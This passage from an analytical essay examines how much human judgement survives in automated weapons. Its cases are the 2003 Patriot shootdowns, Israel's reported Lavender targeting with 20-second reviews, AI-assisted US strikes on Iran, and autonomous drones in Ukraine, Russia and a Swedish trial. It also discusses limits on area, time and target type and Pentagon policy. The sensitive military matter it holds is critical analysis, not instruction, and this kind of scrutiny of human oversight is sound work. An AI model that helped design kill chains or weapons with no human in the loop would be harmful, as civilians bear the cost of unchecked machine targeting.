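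Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq when a ballistic missile appeared on Patriot screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, destroying one F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

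If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The standby arrangement let a person control whether the launchers were ready, and the officer readied them without realising that this would also make them fire. Central Command's summary described the order differently. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles after two batteries and the centre itself all identified the same hostile missile, with each report making the other units more confident.

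The most detailed description of the screens comes from a Texas television station. Its reporter had spent weeks with the battalion but left the battery before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reported that the display showed a missile launched from Iraq, predicted that it would hit the battery itself, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked.

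Nobody has published an exact time for this decision, but by Riggs's account it took seconds. Whether the track's speed would have changed the decision depends on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, in which case its speed should have shown them that it wasn't one. Hawley and Scharre wrote that there was no object. Electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and the Patriot missile, finding no target there, locked on to a nearby F/A-18. A false track might have had a missile's speed as well as its symbol.

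About 100 miles to the south, the label for White's lead aircraft on another battery's screen changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had more time because they were further from the supposed threat. Riggs's sources said that the officers held fire, despite orders to launch, while they examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. This is the closest thing in the war to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that extra time helped. But the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not check this account against a recording.

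### What the investigators concluded about training and vigilance

American Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion. The Army considered it unacceptable that 18 per cent of these 11 targets were friendly. But the Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

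Trusting even very good software was a poor policy because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, software that mistook only one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false warnings as true ones. Crews needed to check whether a missile symbol was correct. The Board found that they had instead learned to trust the system, under a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

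Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, saw the problem as one of vigilance. Hawley recalled him asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley agreed that people are bad at long periods of monitoring. The crew that shot down the Tornado, however, were alert. They noticed the symbol, sent the challenge and acted within the minute, but they did not question whether the symbol was correct.

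Hawley traced that failure to decisions made years earlier. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, described a chain of causes:

1. Designers automated functions without working out what they were leaving for the operators to do, or whether people could do it.
2. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses or the operating procedures.
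3. Apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 convinced the Army that the system was reliable.
4. Units trained crews in what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and put inexperienced people in key positions.
5. Crews accepted the machine's recommendations out of automation bias.

Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that it would have problems with automatic mode. The board's reports are also classified, so outsiders know its criticisms of training mainly from the passages Hawley quotes. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

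For about 20 years, American air-defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience the requirement had little effect, because developers and commanders considered it met if someone was sitting at the console. He came to believe that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The inquiries also blamed isolation, which calls for a different remedy. An Army briefing in 2003 advised operating the batteries manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The British inquiry used "autonomous" to describe a battery working without its headquarters, whatever mode its software was in. A crew cut off from headquarters can approve every shot by hand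 and still not know whether the target is friendly.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot crews launched nothing more in that war, and no more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley thought the new rule would often make Patriot too slow against ballistic missiles and had in effect removed it from the fight. He accepted automatic fire in some situations, because a crew facing dozens of missiles at once could not judge each one. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

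### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because they believed a missile was coming. Officers approving strikes on suspected militants in Gaza did not usually face such a deadline, yet some reportedly spent less time on each decision than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that there were as many as 37,000 of these targets and that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

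Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or examine the intelligence behind the choice. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

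An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. If the reports are accurate, the army could have checked far more carefully with a modest number of people, though it would have struck more slowly.

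Checking that the target was a man could catch a mistake only when the person wrongly listed was a woman. If the program's errors fell equally on men and women, the check would reduce the error rate from 10 to about 5 per cent. But a program that looks for people who resemble militants will mostly make mistakes about men. If nine in ten of the wrongly listed people were men, the rate would fall only to about 9 per cent. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. An officer who checked only a target's sex could not have told the men among them from fighters.

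The raw intelligence may have contained information that would have changed the decision, but nobody could have read much of it in 20 seconds. Correctly identifying the target also would not have settled whether a strike was lawful. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", helped the army strike people at home at night with their families. To weigh the harm to a family, someone would have had to find out who was in the house at the time, and checking the target's name could not show that.

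The Israeli military disputed this account. It confirmed that intelligence officers used AI but said the output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a short news summary, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes. Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

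The two sides agree on more than they seem to. An officer can make the final decision on every name from an advisory system and still accept nearly all of them after 20 seconds. The two sides mainly disagree about what the review consisted of. The army could help settle this by publishing how long reviews took, what officers had to read and how often they rejected a name.

The evidence for the critical account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian published similar findings, but The Conversation pointed out that it used the same six sources, so its report is not independent confirmation. Fortune said it could not verify the claims. Six insiders describing the same practice deserve to be taken seriously, particularly as they were admitting their own part in it. But the 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit, so it does not establish an average for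 the army. The practice may also have changed after the early weeks that the sources described.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran and more than 2,000 by 5 March, about a week in. Central Command said AI tools helped its staff manage the enormous amount of data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The military's main platform for this kind of work is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Every American regional command uses it, and the Pentagon decided in March to give it permanent funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

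A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. The time available to consider each target also depends on how many people shared the approvals and when they made them. If ten officers shared the approvals equally and worked around the clock, each would have had more than 14 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, in which case the strike rate would not show how quickly they made those decisions.

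To bound the human time per decision, one would need to know how many people took part and when they started, and Central Command's totals count only targets. The arithmetic can still show what different standards of care would cost:

| Time spent on each target | Total for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in one day, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds by one person | 5.6 hours | 1 |
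| 10 minutes by one person | 167 hours | 21 |
| 10 minutes each by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander | 500 hours | 63 |

A large headquarters could find 63 people, so the strike figures do not show whether the review was careful or whether an officer could have learned anything that would have changed a decision.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reported a defence official's account of how the military might use generative AI. Officers would give a chatbot a list of possible targets, ask it which to strike first and vet its answer. The article also mentioned that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an Iranian school, but the official's account described a possible use and did not establish that AI had any part in that strike.

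People still choose from a list that software has ranked, but if officers have time to examine only the top 50 names out of 500, the ranking determines which 450 nobody looks at. The officers' review could reveal a bad target near the top more easily than an error in the ranking.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. CNN, which reported his remarks, noted that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. His statement could be true whether an officer studies each target for an hour or approves 50 at a glance.

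### The revised targeting doctrine

American practice may be moving from approval towards a veto. On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported on a new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April without an announcement. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, says the doctrine moves people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts. A commander would supervise the AI's recommendations, watch for civilians and be able to veto an attack, sometimes within seconds.

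If that reading is right, the change is from management by consent to management by exception. A single officer who needed the full 30-second veto window to judge each attack would be unable to judge about a quarter of them at the pace of the first day in Iran, according to the queueing arithmetic for vetoes. More officers would reduce that share.

However, the Pentagon had not released the document, and the blog's description is an interpretation of a news report. Doctrine that permits a veto arrangement for some weapons, such as missile defences, would be a much smaller change than doctrine that makes it normal for air strikes. The description also fits poorly with Hegseth's assurance and with the Army's targeting manual, which gives commanders final authority to approve targets.

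### Fast approval after slow analysis

A short final decision can be reasonable if other people have already done the work. Global Security Review defended American practice on the grounds that software sorts and ranks information, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the proposed strike, and a commander makes the final decision. If a team has studied a strike for two days, the commander who approves it in 20 seconds may know that the team is reliable and need only confirm that nothing has changed. Counting only those 20 seconds would badly understate the human effort.

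The defence is good when the earlier checks are separate from the software and from each other. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each catch half of the errors that reach them. If their checks are independent, about 12 wrong targets get through. If all three rely on the same summary from the same program, they may all miss the same 50. A lawyer may also assume the target's identity is correct and consider only whether a strike on such a person would be lawful.

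In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre each seemed to confirm what the others had detected. Central Command found that this made them more confident that there was a missile, when there was none. The crew that shot down the Tornado also relied on the programmers' definition of an anti-radiation missile and on the rules for firing in self-defence. Other people had written both earlier, without time pressure, but both were wrong for Iraq.

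For Gaza, the defence depends on whether analysts examined each person on Lavender's list before an officer saw the name, which is disputed. If they did, 20 seconds might have been enough for a final check. But the officers who spoke to +972 described a final check with no requirement to examine the intelligence at any point.

Earlier analysis, like a commander's plan, can go out of date before the strike. Whoever gives final approval therefore needs at least enough time and recent enough information to check the facts that could have changed since the analysts finished.

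### Attacks that people refused

Wartime records overrepresent attacks that went wrong, because a pilot's death leads to an inquiry and a correct refusal to fire usually does not. Riggs reported that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks in 2003. If there were only 200, alongside nine real missiles, about 96 per cent of the missile tracks were false. American crews fired on only two friendly aircraft. Either people rejected nearly all the false tracks or the software dropped them before anyone had to act, and nobody has published figures that would show which.

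On at least one occasion, people clearly refused to fire. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its headquarters and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, according to Riggs's sources. The battery had the same equipment as when it shot White down about a day earlier, but it had since experienced the software being wrong.

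Other air-defence crews have faced similar choices with very different amounts of time. Scharre described the Soviet case below, and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence accidents, covers the ships and the Iranian battery:

| Who decided | Time available | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet early-warning officer Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, and was right |
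| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes | Shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people |
| USS Sides, 1988 | About the same | Saw the same radar data and did not fire |
| Iranian Tor battery, 2020 | About 10 seconds | Shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people |

The crew of the Vincennes had several times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado. The ship's software correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. His ship had the same data and less automation, but only the Vincennes was in a gun battle, so comparing the two ships cannot show what made the difference.

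In Iran, the operator had only ten seconds to decide. He tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. Even so, the aircraft's height, speed and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as an airliner. Petrov, by contrast, needed no extra data, because he drew on knowledge beyond what his screen showed to reason that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

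A count of refusals would test human control better than the time per approval. If software is wrong about a known share of its targets, the share of those errors that people catch can be no higher than:

refusal rate ÷ error rate

At the reported error rate of 10 per cent, an officer who refuses one name in 100 catches at most a tenth of the mistakes, however long he spends on each name. An officer who refuses 10 in 100 may have caught every mistake, or may have refused ten real militants and approved every mistake. Someone could find out only by later investigating a sample of both the approved and the refused names, with better evidence than the officer had.

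## Machines that operate without human contact, from minutes to days

An officer can refuse an attack only if the machine requests approval first and can receive the reply. Some machines fly, sail or dive out of contact for all or part of a mission, so people have to make every decision about their targets beforehand. Periods without contact range from seconds to months, and are usually shortest for weapons and longest for unarmed survey vessels.

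### How long different machines work alone

Many small attack drones can fly the last few seconds of an attack without an operator. The operator picks out a specific vehicle on her screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone finishes the attack even if jamming cuts the video feed. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a digest of a New York Times report, describes both armies in Ukraine using drones that sometimes do this. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change before impact.

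Interceptors, which destroy other drones in the air, can work alone for a little longer. Ukraine's Octopus, which Britain agreed in 2025 to help mass-produce, hunts Shahed attack drones at night, at low altitude and under jamming. Its software does the final homing, so the crew need not approve each shot, but this does not establish whether the crew or the software picks which drone to chase. A Swedish interceptor, the K100XR, finds, tracks and destroys drones without outside control, according to InternetUA's *У Швеції створили дрон-перехоплювач, який здатен самостійно виявляти та знищувати цілі* (2026). It flies at over 350 km/h and reaches targets up to three kilometres away, which takes about half a minute at full speed.

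Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). Scharre puts its flying time at about two and a half hours, compared with a few minutes for an ordinary anti-radar missile. The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises up to nine hours for a later model, the Harop. But the Harop sends video to an operator who can choose the target and call off the attack, so it may spend less time without human contact than the Harpy, even though it flies longer.

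Uncrewed submarines work alone for the longest. The Norwegian company Kongsberg rates its HUGIN Endurance, an unarmed vessel that surveys the seabed, for missions of up to 15 days. The larger Orca, which Boeing built for the US Navy, has a range of about 6,500 nautical miles, a distance it would cover in 90 days at three knots. The Navy wants the Orca to lay mines. One candidate is the Hammerhead, a moored mine that would release a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine, possibly long after the Orca had left.

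| Machine | How long it can work alone | Armed? | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with lock-on | Seconds | Yes | The exact object |
| K100XR | About half a minute at full speed | Yes, against drones | When to launch, and that the target is a drone |
| Octopus | Minutes | Yes, against drones | When to launch, and that the target is a drone |
| Harpy | About 2.5 hours | Yes | The search area and the kinds of radar |
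| Harop | Up to 9 hours, but with a video link to an operator | Yes | The search area |
| HUGIN Endurance | Up to 15 days | No | The route and the survey |
| Orca | About 90 days at three knots | Intended to lay mines | The route and where to lay them |

The longer figures measure endurance, which is only an upper limit on how long a machine operates without human contact. In 2020 one of the Pentagon's Overlord test ships sailed some 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, about 97 per cent of the way in autonomous mode. People monitored it throughout and could have taken over, so the share of the voyage it spent in human contact was low or high depending on whether monitoring counts as contact.

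### Why forces give up contact

Jamming is the usual reason machines operate without human contact in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes flight without a constant live link as fairly common there. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the newsletter writer craigssmith recalled that the systems he had examined a few months earlier still needed a person to choose the target, but could then navigate, keep going under jamming and complete the strike.

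Submerged vessels are hard to contact because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. They have to use sound, which carries little data and travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second. A message sent over 30 kilometres takes 20 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 20, and anyone listening may hear both. The vessel can surface to use a satellite, but an enemy may then see it.

Aerial drones may also keep radio silence to avoid detection. The MS001, a Shahed variant that Ukraine shot down in 2025, could choose its own targets, according to a Ukrainian general quoted by TechSpot. It still carried a radio modem for sending data and communicating with other drones. A modem lets a crew follow the drone's progress, but defenders can also detect its signals and learn that the drone is coming.

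Some attacks also arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. If 60 drones approach within five minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the judgements take 30 minutes of officer time. Six officers could just keep up if the drones arrived at even intervals, but it would take about nine to keep each officer busy less than 70 per cent of the time.

These reasons justify different lengths of time without human contact. When the area around a target is jammed, a person can still choose that target earlier in the flight, while images are still coming through. A large number of incoming missiles justifies skipping human approval for a few minutes to shoot at those missiles, but it doesn't justify letting a drone hunt for trucks for an hour. DARPA's CODE aircraft kept operating without a communications link for extended periods, but their targets were virtual.

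### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist, followed by Ars Technica, reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine about two years earlier. The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now develops drones. A group of ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Their operators then switched them to an onboard mode nicknamed "Terminator mode", and the drones searched a defined area and attacked what they found. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the operators had no video feed or other connection to the drones after that.

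*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drones killed at least two soldiers, and Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that they destroyed a truck. The drones sent back no pictures, so this information must have come from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone.

Almost nothing about the software is public. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that AI identified the targets. Both accounts could be true if the software recognised people and vehicles but could not tell which side they were on. Kokhanovskyy's summary, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", suggests that this was the case.

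If so, the only human judgement about targets was that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter. That might have been correct on that day, but the drones could not have spared a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. Artillery crews make a similar judgement when they shell a trench they cannot see, but their shells land within a minute or so and do not follow someone who runs away.

The only source for the story is a man with a commercial interest in being thought a pioneer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially has no weapons in service that select and attack targets without people, and it bans AI in the final stage of an interception. That ban is hard to reconcile with the lock-on drones Ukrainian forces use every day, so official policy is weak evidence that the test never happened. The claim that the test was the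 first is also doubtful. United Nations investigators wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without needing a data link, though the investigators did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kokhanovskyy was building a battery of 64 interceptor drones as his next project, and that it would need people only at the last step. A person would therefore approve its attacks on machines, even though nobody had approved the reported attacks on soldiers.

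### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the next case is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. It was a Molniya, a cheap attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flying in a group of about six. The New York Times published an investigation in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised in detail.

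Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that its software picked the exact target on arrival. They reasoned from several pieces of evidence:

| What they reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals | Nobody steered them by radio | Whether software or a preset route decided where they hit |
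| None of the group of about six was transmitting | No operator was watching live video by radio | The same |
| Each recovered drone shown to reporters held an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars | The drones could run image recognition on board | Which program was running |
| The computer's memory held pictures of the terrain | The drone could hold its course by comparing them with the ground below | What it did at the end of the flight |
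| Its code showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack | Somebody meant it to choose its own target | What it detected on this flight |

A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also be radio-silent, but it would carry a spool of cable, and none of the descriptions mention one. The code is the strongest evidence, because the other findings would also fit a drone that flew to fixed coordinates. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the Russians had left the code unencrypted and readable.

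Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza pointed out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nobody has published a record of what the software recognised in the drone's last seconds. The claim in most accounts that the propane tanks were the target is therefore an inference from the drone's programming and destination.

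According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up there, so the deaths may not have come from a mistake about the target. If it had worked as intended, it would have hit the tanks, and the people nearby might still have died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asked who had intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone could expect to find civilians. An operator with a live picture could have seen the people and turned the drone away, but one willing to attack that place might have gone ahead.

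Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Researchers had seen signs of such drones before. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) described the V2U, a drone that appeared to choose targets by itself and to coordinate with others using visual markings. The evidence was its behaviour on the battlefield, which is less direct than readable code. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that an earlier Molniya had been found with a camera and a computer but no antenna.

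Both countries are still experimenting. Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May, and its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects its own targets in occupied Crimea. In September Anthropic, an American AI company, said it had stopped a Russian group from using its Claude models to write software for an autonomous swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). No published evidence links that group to the July strike.

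### The Swedish trial

In September 2026, news of a Swedish trial made the drone involved sound like the same kind of weapon. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reported that it required no human input and had "zero external comms". In the trial, held in January on a snow-covered test range, a BAE Systems drone running software from the start-up Scaleout detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

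People were more involved than the headline implies. InternetUA's summary of the TechRadar report describes a continuous link and a pilot who stood by throughout but never had to step in. Someone pressed a button to start the run, and people had set limits on what the software could do. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, says the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The two descriptions are compatible if the drone had a link but its software did not depend on it. In that case, the trial tested whether the software could select a target without help, while people on the ground could still intervene.

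Scaleout has described tests with a different aircraft in Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18 °C, so the company may have flown more than one version. The targets included a command vehicle and a missile launcher's carrier. This task is near its easiest when the targets are military vehicles on snow with no traffic around them.

| | Near Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10 | About 6 | 1 |
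| Contact during the attack | None | None, judging by the wreckage and radio silence | Live link and a standby pilot |
| Place | Part of a battlefield | A petrol station in a city | An area that a person drew on a map of a test range |
| Kind of target | Anything, or anything the software recognised | Probably propane tanks | Military vehicles, ranked by value |
| Result | At least two soldiers reported killed | Three civilians killed | Explosive dropped on an engineering vehicle |

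A person drew the map, but the software ranked the engineering vehicle above the other objects, using values that somebody had chosen in advance. On a real battlefield, the most valuable vehicle might be parked beside a house. A ranking by military value alone would send the drone there first, unless the map excluded the whole street.

### Area, time and target type in place of contact

Boulanin and colleagues proposed limits on a weapon's area of operation, duration of operation and target types. These limits can replace part of what a person in contact with the weapon would do. How much they replace depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself.

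Target type is the most effective limit when civilians own nothing that resembles the target. A farmer's truck does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so a Harpy is unlikely to mistake one for the other, even after two hours. But the limit restricts only what the weapon aims at, so it does not protect a family living next to the radar. A commander could not know about a family that arrived after launch.

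On the 50-drone patrol, three civilian vehicles an hour made an arrival almost certain within two hours. The same calculation works for other places and for any time since a person last found the area clear. At an average rate of *λ* arrivals per hour, the chance of at least one after *t* hours is:

1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

The patrol's square was ten kilometres on each side. Vehicles enter across the edge, so the number entering should depend on the length of the edge rather than the area. A square one kilometre on each side has an edge a tenth as long, so it should get a tenth as many vehicles, or about 0.3 an hour. On a remote stretch of sea, a civilian boat might enter once in two weeks, or 0.003 times an hour.

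| Time since the last check | Ten-kilometre square | One-kilometre square | Remote sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5% | 0.25% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2.5 hours | Over 99.9% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 9 hours | Over 99.9% | 93% | 2.7% |
| 15 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 66% |

To keep this chance below 5 per cent, a commander would have to check the large square every minute and the small one every ten minutes, but could leave the stretch of sea unchecked for about 17 hours. No single time limit suits all three. A one-hour limit on time without contact would be needlessly strict at sea, yet it would allow a 95 per cent chance of an arrival in the large square.

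If the software wrongly attacks one in a hundred of the vehicles that enter, the chance of at least one such attack in the large square over two and a half hours is about 7 per cent. This does not include people killed because they are near a real target.

Civilians also leave the large square. If they stay for 20 minutes on average, the chance that at least one is there at any particular moment levels off at about 63 per cent as the time since the last check grows. This is the better figure for a weapon that strikes once at an unpredictable time, but the number of arrivals matters more for drones that search continuously and attack whatever they find.

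The calculation assumes that civilians arrive independently of one another, but in a war they often don't. Shelling can send a whole village down one road within minutes, so a rate measured on a quiet morning may be far too low by the afternoon. The calculation also assumes that the operator checked the entire area, but a glance at one drone's camera covers only one field.

The limits on the Zaporizhzhia drone appeared quite strict, since it had a single destination, a short time to search and apparently a narrow class of target. They protected no one, because people were at the destination before the drone took off. Limits can replace human contact only where they keep the weapon away from civilians, and whoever sets them has to know enough about the place to do that. People disagree separately about what the law should require of those limits.

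### The military case and the objections

If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator a kilometre short of the target, the drone has to turn back, crash or carry on by itself, and armies want it to carry on. An operator's transmissions can also attract an attack. With onboard software, one crew can launch several drones and leave before the drones reach their targets.

Such weapons might sometimes also be safer for civilians. The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no person involved, but some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). A jammed drone with no recognition software can crash anywhere, and an artillery barrage hits whatever is in its path. A drone whose software reliably found the one radar in a village would be safer than either. It would compare less well with a drone that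 has a working link to its operator, or with no attack at all.

Another argument for these machines is that the other side will build them anyway. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that battlefield incentives would remove humans from targeting completely. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, replied that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own legal obligations. They are right about the law, but a commander who is losing drones to jamming will still feel pressure to use such machines.

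Schwarz and Dorsey also held that only a person can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A person can do that before launch if the target is a radar on an empty hill, but can only guess if nobody has seen the target yet and it is in a place where people come and go.

Investigators may have little to examine after a strike. Small Wars Journal warned that a drone without a data link leaves no video feed or operator's log, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is a partial counterexample, because Ukrainian experts could read the drones' computers and learn what kinds of object they would attack. A piloted drone's wreckage might not have revealed that. The experts were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that nobody had encrypted the code. An army could fit its drones with protected recorders, but a weapon that destroys itself may destroy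 its recorder too, and the enemy will often hold whatever survives. It is even harder to decide who should answer for a strike that nobody chose, especially one by a swarm.

If both sides let machines respond to attacks without human approval, a false alarm could set off a response and a counter-response before anyone had checked whether the attack was real. Small Wars Journal compared this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. The risk is greatest with the fastest weapons, where the argument for skipping approval is also strongest.

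Nobody can recall a slow machine while it is out of contact. If a ceasefire begins on the third day of an uncrewed submarine's 15-day mission, the crew ashore may have to wait for it to surface before they can send it new orders. The delay does no harm if the submarine is mapping the seabed. If it is laying mines, its orders need an expiry time, a set time to surface for new orders, or a rule that it does nothing if it receives no reply. Each of these safeguards makes the weapon less useful to a military that expects jamming, because an enemy could then stop it by blocking contact.

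## What weapons policy and treaty drafts require

A commander who sends a weapon out of contact has considerable freedom to choose its area, time limit and targets. Her country's policy restricts her choice, as do the laws of war, which apply to every weapon. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on one.

The Pentagon adopted its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official who later oversaw its revision, called that version "in many ways the world's first policy statement" on such weapons, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

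### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central clause requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

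The clause covers what a weapon allows its commander to do, so a drone whose commander can choose the search area and call off the attack might satisfy it even if most commanders never call one off. Other clauses require that operators be trained and that anyone who uses the weapon do so with appropriate care and obey the laws of war. The controls must also show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. This requirement could prevent mistakes like the one in John Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which an officer ordered the Patriot launchers to ready without realising that they would then fire.

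No clause sets a ratio of machines to supervisors or a minimum frequency of contact between them. The directive calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but these apply to the machine's performance, so a drone could meet them regardless of how many drones its operator supervised.

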